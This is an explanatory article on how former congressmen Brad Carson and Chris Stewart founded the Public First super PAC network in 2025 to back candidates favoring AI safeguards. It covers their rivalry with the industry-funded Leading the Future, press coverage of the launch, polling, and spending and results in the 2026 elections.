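# The founding of Public First by Brad Carson and Chris Stewart in 2025

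## The two founders and the election money they set out to oppose

Public First is a network of American political groups that works to elect candidates who favor safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of the US House of Representatives, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, announced it in late November 2025. The network has a nonprofit at its center and one super PAC for each party. Carson and Stewart hoped to raise $50 million to counter Leading the Future, which technology investors and executives had launched in August with an announced $100 million.

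A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to elect or defeat candidates. Super PACs date from 2010, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which let corporations and unions spend without limit on elections, and a related case, *SpeechNow v. FEC*. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that a super PAC may not give money to a federal candidate or party and must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). It also may not coordinate with a campaign. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists the prohibited donors as foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations.

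The reporting rule does not require the donor on record to be the original source of the money. A common intermediary is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named for a section of the tax code. The IRS allows a 501(c)(4) some political activity as long as politics is not its primary activity, and the group generally does not have to name its donors. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. This is usually called "dark money," a term that Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) applies to groups that spend on elections without disclosing where their money came from. Both AI networks include a 501(c)(4).

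Much of the quarrel between them concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Congress came close to using that power on AI in 2025. A provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have stopped states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). The House passed a version in May, but the Senate struck it on 1 July. Hung (2026) interprets the Senate vote as a clear rejection of the moratorium in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had supported the idea. Less than eight weeks after the vote, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a new political fund.

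### Leading the Future

Leading the Future went public on 25 August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz Backs $100 Million Pro-AI Political Push* (2025) named Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman and the AI search company Perplexity among the early backers. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) added the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. OpenAI itself was not on the list, and Greg Brockman gives in a personal capacity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* treats that distinction as weak and is nearly as critical of Perplexity's arrangement. The law bars government contractors such as Perplexity from making these donations, but $100,000 reached Leading the Future through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

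The $100 million was the group's own figure. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that the group claimed to have already raised the money, while others described it as an amount the group planned to spend. In June 2026, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* put the total raised at more than $75 million, which suggests that part of the $100 million was either a pledge or went to parts of the network that file no donor reports.

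Two operatives, one from each party, run the group. Zac Moffatt heads the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that they planned to support friendly candidates in both parties, oppose politicians they saw as holding the industry back, and start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Moffatt and Vlasto spoke of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation", and they promised to be "the counterforce". The network was therefore presenting itself as a counterweight to people like Carson and Stewart three months before the two set out to counter it.

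Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Vlasto had been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023, Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors, and Moore noted that both groups paired super PACs with 501(c)(4) nonprofits. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, the crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in the 2024 general elections. Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic, lost his seat to a Republican the industry favored. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. It also backed Democrats, including Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who won Senate seats and later voted for the industry's legislation.

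It is unclear how far the money decided these races. Brown was a Democrat defending a seat in a state that Donald Trump carried easily, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes only that Fairshake "played a role". Conway, who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with the group over its $12 million of ads for Brown's opponent, but helped to fund Leading the Future a year later.

The method works without persuading voters about crypto or AI, as danieleth explains in the Substack post *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. The committee works out which politicians side with the industry, then buys ads for them and against their opponents. The ads praise or attack candidates on whatever voters care about most, such as healthcare or inflation, and never mention the industry's issue. They are meant to influence other politicians, who see that a vote to regulate may bring millions of dollars in hostile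 advertising at the next primary, while a vote against regulation carries little risk. For this reason, danieleth had expected the AI industry to reach the kind of political dominance that crypto had won, "unless something changes".

danieleth favors regulation and writes as an opponent of Leading the Future. Even so, advertising from 2026 fits the description fairly well. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In one, Think Big, the network's committee for Democrats, vouched for Ben McAdams of Utah as someone who "fought back against MAGA". Another ad promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network also supported, as a "MAGA warrior". A viewer of either would have learned nothing about AI policy.

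Leading the Future's network argued openly about AI through an offshoot, Build American AI, which it unveiled in the autumn of 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the group would spend at least $10 million by the following spring on advertising about issues, not candidates, to press for federal rules in place of state ones. As a nonprofit, Build American AI need not disclose its donors, but the network's super PACs do disclose theirs. Transformer counts the super PACs' disclosure in Leading the Future's favor, but adds that Build American AI almost certainly has other donors whose names are not public.

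### The first target

A threat of this kind works only if politicians know what provoked it. On 17 November 2025, Moffatt and Vlasto announced that Leading the Future's first target would be Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and former Palantir engineer who was running for the Manhattan congressional seat of the retiring Jerrold Nadler. Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025) reported that the two accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI.

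The legislation was the RAISE Act, a New York bill that requires the largest AI companies to publish safety protocols against serious misuse of their technology. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of the large technology companies, identified Bores as the bill's lead sponsor and congratulated him on the attack the same day. Bores told reporters that if the companies feared regulation by people who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves".

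When Carson and Stewart announced their network, Leading the Future had named one opponent, Bores, but no exact amount. Bores (2026) recalls learning in a call on 16 November that the super PAC had pledged "millions" against the campaign, and hearing a figure of at least $10 million only three weeks later, after Public First's launch. Bores lost the primary in June 2026, though the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened, so the defeat is weak evidence that the attack worked.

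Congressional Republicans revived preemption in the same week as the attack on Bores. On 20 November, they tried at the last minute to add a preemption clause to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass (Bullock, 2025). Carson and Stewart went public within days.

### Brad Carson

Carson came to AI late, after a career in elected office, the military and universities. He represented eastern Oklahoma in the House for two terms, from 2001 to 2005, and gave up the seat to run for the Senate, but lost to the Republican Tom Coburn. He later ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses and served in Iraq as an intelligence officer. *Brad Carson*, a staff biography from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists his Defense Department posts: General Counsel of the Army, Under Secretary of the Army and, from 2015, acting Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness, by appointment of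 President Obama. After teaching at the University of Virginia, he became president of the University of Tulsa in July 2021.

He still held that job in late 2023, when he and the technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a 501(c)(4) that lobbies on AI policy. Carson was therefore working on AI policy nearly two years before Leading the Future existed. On 6 May 2025 he announced that he would leave the university to run ARI and a sister organization full time. *University of Tulsa President Brad Carson announces plan to step down* (Johnson, 2025) printed his letter in full. Carson called AI "the most important issue confronting the world today", predicted that governments would settle the norms for it within a few years, and wrote that he wanted "to be involved in this fight". He also gave a more ordinary reason, that his work at the university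 had reached a natural end. The letter does not mention elections.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) got its money from philanthropy. Its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving, Inclusive Abundance Action, Carson and Gastfriend among its supporters, and commits the group to taking no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* traces some of these funds to founders of eBay and Facebook. The largest grant whose size is public is $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. These funders had no product to protect from regulation, but they were not neutral. Open Philanthropy's program exists because its donors think advanced AI could be dangerous.

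Under Carson, the group worked against preemption. In June 2025, while the moratorium was still before the Senate, ARI published a white paper, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025). It reviewed state laws already in force in five areas, including children's online safety and developer transparency, and assessed how likely the moratorium was to void each law.

In a Roll Call profile from early 2026, after the launch, Carson said he worried about near-term harms, such as damage to children and students who let chatbots do their thinking, and about the longer-term danger of "misaligned" AI that people cannot control. He has come to see the two as connected, because institutions weakened by the near-term harms will cope badly with misaligned AI. He also said that he and Stewart would back candidates who oppose selling the best American chips to China. At about the same time, he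 told NOTUS that they were adding election money to lobbying so that candidates would not have to fear "the Death Star" arriving at their doorstep if they so much as raised AI policy. His worries about AI itself fit what he wrote in May 2025, but this last motive is a direct response to Fairshake's method, and he could only have acquired it after August.

### Chris Stewart

Stewart's public record on AI before the launch is shorter. He is an Air Force veteran and author who formerly headed an energy and environment consulting firm. He represented Utah in the House for over a decade, sat on its Intelligence Committee and left Congress in 2023. On 15 October 2025 the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, made him chair of its new team on AI and emerging technology. His super PAC, Defending Our Values PAC, registered about six weeks later, on 25 November, according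 to Citation Needed.

That October, Stewart said in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025) that the team was drawing on the AI Action Plan, President Trump's policy program for the technology, and would pursue innovation and growth "while safeguarding American values". He added that America "cannot afford to fall behind". Moffatt and Vlasto could have agreed with most of what he said. The institute promised to promote transparency and to protect families and workers, but Stewart asked for no particular rule on AI companies.

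By about the time of the launch, Stewart was speaking publicly on a wider range of subjects. An undated program note for Fox News Radio's *From Washington*, from when the White House's "Genesis" order on AI was new, says he discussed how to balance American competitiveness against job losses, privacy and safety. He also discussed a possible executive order that would let the Justice Department challenge state AI rules. The note lists only the topics, so it doesn't show his position on preemption.

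Stewart gave the fullest account of his motives in June 2026, when his super PAC was spending heavily in a Utah primary. He told the Deseret News that his time on the Intelligence Committee had moved him to act. The committee had helped approve Project Maven, a program to bring AI into military intelligence, and he said the work had shown him both the technology's risks and the need to stay ahead of China. He said his concerns came down to "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released".

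This may well be how it happened, but it is a recollection, and the October release offers little support for it. In that release, Stewart did not mention Maven or testing, and the institute's summary of his committee work left out the Intelligence Committee. His concern for children was already on record in January 2023, when he was still in Congress and promoting a bill to keep anyone under 16 off social media.

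## The announcement of November 2025 and how it was reported

Carson and Stewart announced Public First on Tuesday, 25 November 2025, two days before Thanksgiving. Rumors of a super PAC supporting AI regulation had circulated for months. In September, when Leading the Future was only a few weeks old, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reportedly said that Anthropic was "actively working" on a larger super PAC strategy to get more supporters of regulation into Washington. Urwin reports the remark second-hand in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, immediately after reporting that Anthropic had given Public First Action $20 million.

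The remark and the gift may have been two steps of one plan, but the gift came in February 2026, and in Urwin's account of the remark, Clark mentions neither Carson nor Stewart. The remark is decent evidence that Anthropic was thinking about election money by September, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic helped design Public First.

Carson and Stewart appear to have announced the launch on Tuesday, 25 November 2025, although a later WIRED account dates it to December. National Review reported that the founders "announced Tuesday", in a story that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, excerpted under the headline *New Bipartisan Super PAC Network Aims to Put the Brakes on AI*. That Tuesday cannot have been 2 December, because Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation* quoted the press release on Monday,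 1 December. Slashdot placed the announcement "this week", which must mean the week that had just ended. Stewart's super PAC also registered on 25 November. WIRED may have taken its date from Carson's discussion of the launch on CNBC on 2 December, or from the registration of a third super PAC, Public First PAC, on 12 December.

Theodore Schleifer of the New York Times also reported the plan, citing four people with knowledge of it. danieleth, writing soon afterwards, dates the Times report to "last Tuesday", which almost certainly means the day of the announcement. It is less clear whether the report or the press release came out first that day. Schleifer must have started work before the release went out, since he would not have needed four unnamed sources to write it up. The published figures also suggest this. danieleth, relying on press reports, wrote that Public First planned to spend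 between $50 million and $100 million, while the release gave only the lower figure, as a fundraising goal.

Particle.news' *AI Spending War Escalates as Tech-Backed Super PAC Launches $10 Million Drive*, an undated automated digest, names Carson but not Stewart and describes the network as still forming, with an "initial" goal of $50 million. That would fit reports from just before the release, though the automated summary could also have dropped Stewart's name. Most likely, the Times story ran first, perhaps by arrangement, and the founders then officially announced the network, but this is a guess based on how political launches usually go.

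### The press release

Carson and Stewart said in the release that the nonprofit would advocate for AI policy. Early reports generally did not name the two accompanying super PACs, which Citation Needed lists as Defending Our Values PAC, led by Stewart, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson.

The name "Public First" caused confusion from the start. danieleth thought it was a super PAC, but in November the name belonged to the nonprofit. By January 2026, when Roll Call profiled Carson, the nonprofit was appearing as Public First Action. Citation Needed now uses "Public First" for the network's lead committee, the super PAC that registered in December. Coverage from 2025 and 2026 therefore uses the same name for two legally different bodies, of which only the super PAC has to report its donors.

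The founders presented the network as a defense against "anti-safeguard super PACs", which they accused of trying to "kill commonsense guardrails around AI". They said their candidates would stand up to people who wanted to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". Urwin describes Leading the Future and two other such super PACs, which Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up soon after it. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California backs candidates in that state who favor light rules, and the American Technology Excellence Project works against strict AI laws in other states.

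Leading the Future would have rejected the founders' label "anti-safeguard". That same week, its nonprofit arm was running 30-second ads aimed at policymakers. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, summarized the ads as a call for lawmakers to set some AI standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Both networks therefore said they wanted rules. But Leading the Future had just attacked Bores over the RAISE Act, and it wanted preemption when Congress had passed no comparable law. The label was an unfair description of the group's ads but a better one of its actions.

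Stewart's statement in the release began, "This isn't a partisan issue", and asked whether there would be meaningful oversight of AI. He warned that government had failed to act on other emerging technologies and that "we can't afford to make the same missteps". He did not name the technologies, but he most likely meant social media, given his earlier bill to keep children off it. In October, he had said that America could not afford to fall behind. The two positions are compatible, and Stewart went on to hold both, but in under six weeks he had shifted his emphasis from the risk of losing a race to the risk of failing to regulate.

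Carson said that the polls were on their side and promised a coalition that would guard against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". In the passages that reporters quoted, the word "humanity" is the only hint of Carson's longer-term worry about misaligned AI. It is easy to miss at the end of a list whose other items any candidate could campaign on.

The quoted passages of the release mention no specific bill or rule, so a candidate could have agreed with all of them without learning how to vote on anything. One of the first readers to comment under the Slashdot post asked, "Guardrails to accomplish what?", and wondered whether the founders meant unemployment, copyright, students' essays or the *Terminator* films. The question was reasonable, since Carson's list would cover most of those.

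### What the early coverage added

Schleifer's report went furthest beyond the founders' announcement. It covered who was likely to fund the network and whether the public would ever learn their names, neither of which is mentioned in the quoted parts of the release. Its four sources made it independent of the release, but perhaps not of the founders, because most people who know about an unannounced political fund are either setting it up or have been asked to give money.

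The Hill stayed much closer to the release. It presented the groups "as a counterweight to industry-backed groups", which was also how Carson and Stewart wanted people to see them, and the passages that Slashdot reproduced are largely quotations from the release. Slashdot took these passages from a copy on Yahoo and shortened them. In the shortened version, a statement that "the super PAC is reportedly targeting" Alex Bores comes directly after the paragraph on Public First. The super PAC was Leading the Future, but a reader new to the story would have concluded that Carson and Stewart were targeting Bores, who wrote an AI safety bill.

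National Review's headline was the least flattering to the founders, at least for readers who want AI to move fast. Neither founder had proposed to "put the brakes on AI", and the phrase is closer to how Moffatt and Vlasto described their opponents in August. The story's opening is friendlier, describing the industry's money as a "$100 million spending blitz against baseline AI regulations". The word "baseline" suggests that the rules are modest, though the phrase also treats the announced $100 million as already being spent. The Institute for Family Studies reposted the story, which suggests that it had an audience on the right. The day after the launch, Weigel quoted one of the institute's senior fellows, Michael Toscano, who blamed the unpopularity of President Trump's AI policy on an adviser from "Big Tech".

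Carson made the case himself on CNBC on 2 December. The segment's title, "Seeking effective AI guardrails", used the founders' own vocabulary. The network described the launch as that of an "AI safety super PAC", in the singular, which left out the division by party that was central to Carson and Stewart's plan.

Roll Call's profile, published two months after the launch, also relied on an interview. It covers Carson's career and his worries about the Democratic Party well, but gives Public First only two short paragraphs. Roll Call took the $50 million goal and the "anti-safeguard" charge from the founding statement. Urwin's explainer, updated in February 2026, also took its account of the launch from the release. Urwin also wrote that OpenAI had given Leading the Future millions, but the donor was Brockman, not the company.

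The number of outlets that reported the launch is a poor guide to how well anyone had checked it. The Hill, Roll Call and Urwin all drew on one document. CNBC and Roll Call also had Carson as a source, but he was not independent confirmation of his own plans. Only the Times is known to have had other people to ask.

### Leading the Future's line that week

No direct reply from Leading the Future to the announcement has come to light. The closest is Josh Vlasto's comments to Weigel, whose column appeared on the afternoon of 26 November. Vlasto argued that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear a catastrophe from AI. Vlasto argued more broadly that AI would create jobs and improve healthcare and education, and that somebody would control its development, asking, "The United States or China?" Bores answered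 that the group seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

Vlasto probably did not have Public First in mind. Weigel mentions that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm began running its ads "a few days" after the interview, and the ads were already running when the column came out. Vlasto must therefore have spoken several days before 26 November, very probably before Carson and Stewart went public. The ads were probably not a response to Public First either, because a $10 million campaign takes longer than a day to prepare.

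Weigel's column does not mention Public First either, although it was about anger at the AI industry in both parties and came out a day after Carson and Stewart announced a fund to organize that anger. Weigel may have written most of it before the news broke. Or a Thanksgiving-week press release from a group with a fundraising target but no disclosed money may not yet have seemed important.

Vlasto's criticism of Bores would have applied at least as well to Carson, because Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, had helped fund Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would have been harder to use against Stewart, who had a post at a pro-Trump think tank.

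## Electing candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards

In the launch release, as danieleth quotes it, the founders promised to "encourage AI transparency and safeguards", and Stewart called for oversight. They made these goals more specific over the following months.

Carson told Roll Call in January 2026 that candidates should want "reasonable guardrails around AI", a second test alongside his one on chip sales to China. The guardrails test only repeats the slogan, but the chip test is a real one because candidates have to take a side on chip exports, which Congress can vote on.

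In February, Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* lists its subjects as transparency, protecting children, effects on the workforce, national security, whistleblower protections, and how federal and state policymakers should share the work. The questions came close to a platform, but Axios did not report which answers would lose a candidate the network's support. Axios' list omits testing models before release, one of the three aims Stewart gave in June, though the questionnaire may have covered it under national security.

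The founders objected to federal preemption of state AI laws while Congress had nothing to put in their place, a narrower position than their dispute with Leading the Future suggests. Carson opposed President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withhold their funding. But in July he said that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington found a "comprehensive federal approach", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action's first ad supported two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. One was about children's safety online, and the other would write into law the national framework that Trump had called for in an order against state AI laws.

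### One super PAC for each party

The Deseret News traces the network's bipartisan design to surveys in which 80% of voters wanted the government to put guardrails on AI. This support would explain why Carson and Stewart wanted to work with both parties, but not why they needed two committees, since a single super PAC can back both Democrats and Republicans, as Public First PAC does.

The founders do not seem to have explained publicly why they set up a separate committee for each party, but the reason probably lies in primaries. Most House districts lean so far toward one party that the primary decides who will hold the seat. In a Republican primary, an opponent can attack a candidate for accepting help from a group that also elects Democrats, and the same applies in a Democratic primary. Two committees with different names and leaders reduce that problem. A Republican voter in Texas who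 sees an ad from Defending Our Values PAC, which a former Republican congressman runs, has no reason to think of Carson. Leading the Future already had this structure, and Koltai found that it had sent $20 million to its committee for each party.

Both the spending and the ads fit this explanation. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. By late October, only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections. Koltai found that Public First's super PACs, like their rival's, ran ads that seemed friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Two of the ads promoted Texas candidates, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, without mentioning AI. The design therefore let the network reach voters through people they trusted, but also let it give those voters opposite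 impressions of where it stood on Trump.

### How partisan the issue is

Stewart told the Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". The newspaper said the surveys behind this figure asked about guardrails even if they slow AI development, but it did not name a pollster or give a sample size or a breakdown by party. If voters were split evenly between two parties, 80% support overall would require at least 60% in each. Because some voters are independents, the figure makes majority support in both parties likely but does not prove it. danieleth claimed that basically every poll found that both Democrats and Republicans wanted more regulation, but gave no figures.

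"Guardrails" are also easy to support. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told Axios that his group, too, backed candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", so some of Stewart's 80% could agree with either network.

It is harder to show that people vote on the issue. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites an NBC News poll from March 2026 in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The same article reports a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, in which AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39. In October, a New York Times/Siena poll let voters name their most important issue freely. Fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

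An NBC exit poll seems to point the other way, with 56% of its voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, as Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*. Both results can be right, since AI can be a major factor for voters without being their most important issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) of the Center for AI Safety, in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, note that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI, and they call AI's effect on the congressional results unclear.

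The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, and Defending Our Values PAC is neutral on data centers. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who voted against them because of electricity bills may have no view on testing AI models before release.

Politicians are more divided than voters appear to be. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million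 conservative AI project*). The spending suggests that the founders thought they still needed to win support on the American right.

### Whether a smaller network could offset a larger one

danieleth argued soon after the launch that Public First could hold off Leading the Future with a fraction of its money, and that spending by both might even leave supporters of regulation stronger than before. Most of the argument depends on how voters and politicians respond to the money.

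The argument begins with diminishing returns. Voters learn a candidate's name from the first ads in a primary, and those ads are worth more than later ones aimed at people who already know it. If both networks have plenty of money, the richer one pays for ads that do little, so a network with half as much money has more than half the effect. This reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the smaller network spreads its money well. Public First put more than half of its recorded spending into one race, the Bores primary in Manhattan. According to an article on the website of Encode AI, a group that favors regulation, super PACs on that side spent more than $18 million for Bores, compared with $8 million from Leading the Future. Micah Lasher still won, with help from a $10 million contribution by Michael Bloomberg.

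danieleth's next point was that voters want regulation, and that politicians will side with voters once there are large donors on both sides. Most politicians, in this account, privately lean that way already. The claim about private leanings is a guess. The claim about incentives is better, but it requires voters to know which candidate is on their side, and ads that leave AI out do not tell them.

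danieleth expected salience to solve this. Two rival super PACs make a good story, the story gets people talking about AI, and more of them then vote on it. There is some evidence for this in Manhattan, where the flood of ads and mailers appears mainly to have raised Bores' profile, according to KERA News (2026). Nationally, AI did become more important to voters, as the Blue Rose survey found. But people were also worried about data centers and jobs, and it would be difficult to credit the super PACs with much of the change.

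danieleth also expected Leading the Future to waste effort on side issues such as data centers, and this was a good prediction. The group set up a super PAC to support data centers, Building the Future. In the South Carolina Senate race, Stan reports, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

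Finally, danieleth thought that a well-funded opponent would change politicians' calculations more than Leading the Future had, because it would surprise them, whereas they had always known that AI companies could spend heavily. No one has measured this effect, and surprise wears off. Some donors did respond to the fight, though. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give because he did not want AI companies to silence candidates as crypto had.

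By autumn, the pro-regulation side was no longer the smaller one. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's filings showed no new donations for the third quarter. By Gage's count, super PACs on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million on elections up to 6 November, while those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Much of the larger sum came from groups other than Public First. danieleth had raised the possibility of matching Leading the Future dollar for dollar. The 2026 campaign came closer to that than to a test of whether a small network can beat a large one.

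### Objections to the network

Some of the candidates had made no firm public commitment on AI safety. Defending Our Values PAC spent nearly $1 million on Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and had run for his seat when he resigned. Stewart said the PAC had interviewed Maloy about AI legislation like any other candidate. Maloy had mediated between Utah lawmakers and the White House after the administration quashed a state plan to make developers disclose the risks of new models, but the Deseret News reports no promise from Maloy to vote for disclosure or testing. The PAC's ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska focused on his wish to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries, which meets Carson's chip test but has little to do with how companies build their models.

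One reply is that the network is mainly addressing other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted anyone leading a push for regulation to know they could count on support. In June, Carson similarly promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards" (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). This is a better defense of backing Bores, who led the push for the RAISE Act, than of backing Maloy, whose support from a former boss can be explained without reference to AI.

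Critics also object that the network serves Anthropic, its largest known backer. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports critics' view that the company is pushing policies that would benefit its business. Campaign Legal Center places Anthropic in the same small group of interested donors as OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports the charge that the safety campaign is meant to sideline American companies that favor open-source models. Rules can have this effect even if it isn't their purpose, because large companies can absorb testing and paperwork costs more easily than small ones. Maloy's primary opponent, Phil Lyman, made the Anthropic connection a campaign issue.

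Carson was lobbying on AI before Public First existed, and he told CNBC that employees of OpenAI and Google had also donated. A spokesman said that Anthropic had restricted its $20 million gift to public education. Rules on the largest developers would also bind Anthropic. These points partly answer concerns about Anthropic's influence, but the company still has an interest in what the rules say, and voters who cannot see the other donors cannot judge how much that interest affects Public First.

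CNBC also found that the two networks' policies overlap. Both want protections for children online and can accept a national standard. Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act after Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, but it continued to oppose Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. The networks still differ in degree over how much companies must report, what they pay if they do not, and whether states may act before Congress does, and these differences decide whether a law has any force.

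### The 2026 record

The party balance of Public First's spending depends almost entirely on Bores. Citation Needed counts $23.3 million across 14 races, including $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. Bores's Manhattan race accounts for $13.2 million of the Democratic support. Without it, support for Democrats falls to about $2.4 million, well under half the amount spent supporting Republicans.

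This tally is incomplete. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado. The tally can't include that sum, because it shows only about $838,000 spent against Republicans, of which $740,000 went against Daniel Franzese in Florida. Stan also puts the spending on Bores higher, at about $15 million. In federal filings that Koltai examined shortly before the election, Public First Action and Public First PAC had together given about $19.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $8.2 million to Defending Our Values PAC. Subtracting either figure for Bores from the $19.4 million leaves between $4 million and $6 million for other Democrats. Outside Manhattan, spending on Republicans is still higher than spending on Democrats, but by less than the tally shows. Reports covering the end of the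 campaign were due on 3 December and may change the balance.

Public First did well in the primaries. By early July, CNBC counted 11 races in which Public First had backed a candidate, and only Bores had lost. Leading the Future's record was about as good. Of its 28 candidates, 25 had advanced and two had not yet faced voters. These records are weak evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that super PACs raise their win rates by giving modest sums to candidates who are going to win anyway. Kovacevich made the related point that AI super PACs usually support incumbents.

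November was harder for the Republicans whom either network had helped. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most Republicans backed by AI money lost in the closest races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it also had losses. Rhett Marques, whom it had supported with $960,000 in an Alabama primary, lost to the Democrat Shomari Figures in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. Ricketts won an unexpectedly close race in Nebraska, where the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent and Public First had spent $263,000 in the primary.

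The clearest general-election success was in Colorado, where Evans lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. Even there, another super PAC focused on AI regulation had spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary, and Republican incumbents were losing elsewhere for reasons unrelated to Public First.

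## The $50 million target and the path of the money

The $50 million in the launch release was a fundraising goal, and the Times reported the same target. Carson and Stewart named no donor, and in the passages that reporters quoted they did not say how much they already had. danieleth's higher range, $50 million to $100 million, was for the network's planned spending on the 2026 elections. The network might have to raise more than that to meet its spending plan, because some of the money may go elsewhere.

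The Times expected Anthropic executives and AI safety advocates to donate. danieleth also expected donations from early investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, and perhaps from Anthropic itself. Both were right about Anthropic, whose employees have since given most of the money from named individuals.

Public First's $50 million target was half of the $100 million that its rival, Leading the Future, announced in August, and 40% of the $125 million that, according to NOTUS, the group said it and its affiliates had raised by the end of 2025. But Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* found only $50.1 million for the main super PAC in that year's federal filings, about the same as the target. The $125 million includes money raised by nonprofits, which outsiders cannot check.

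### From the donor to the super PAC

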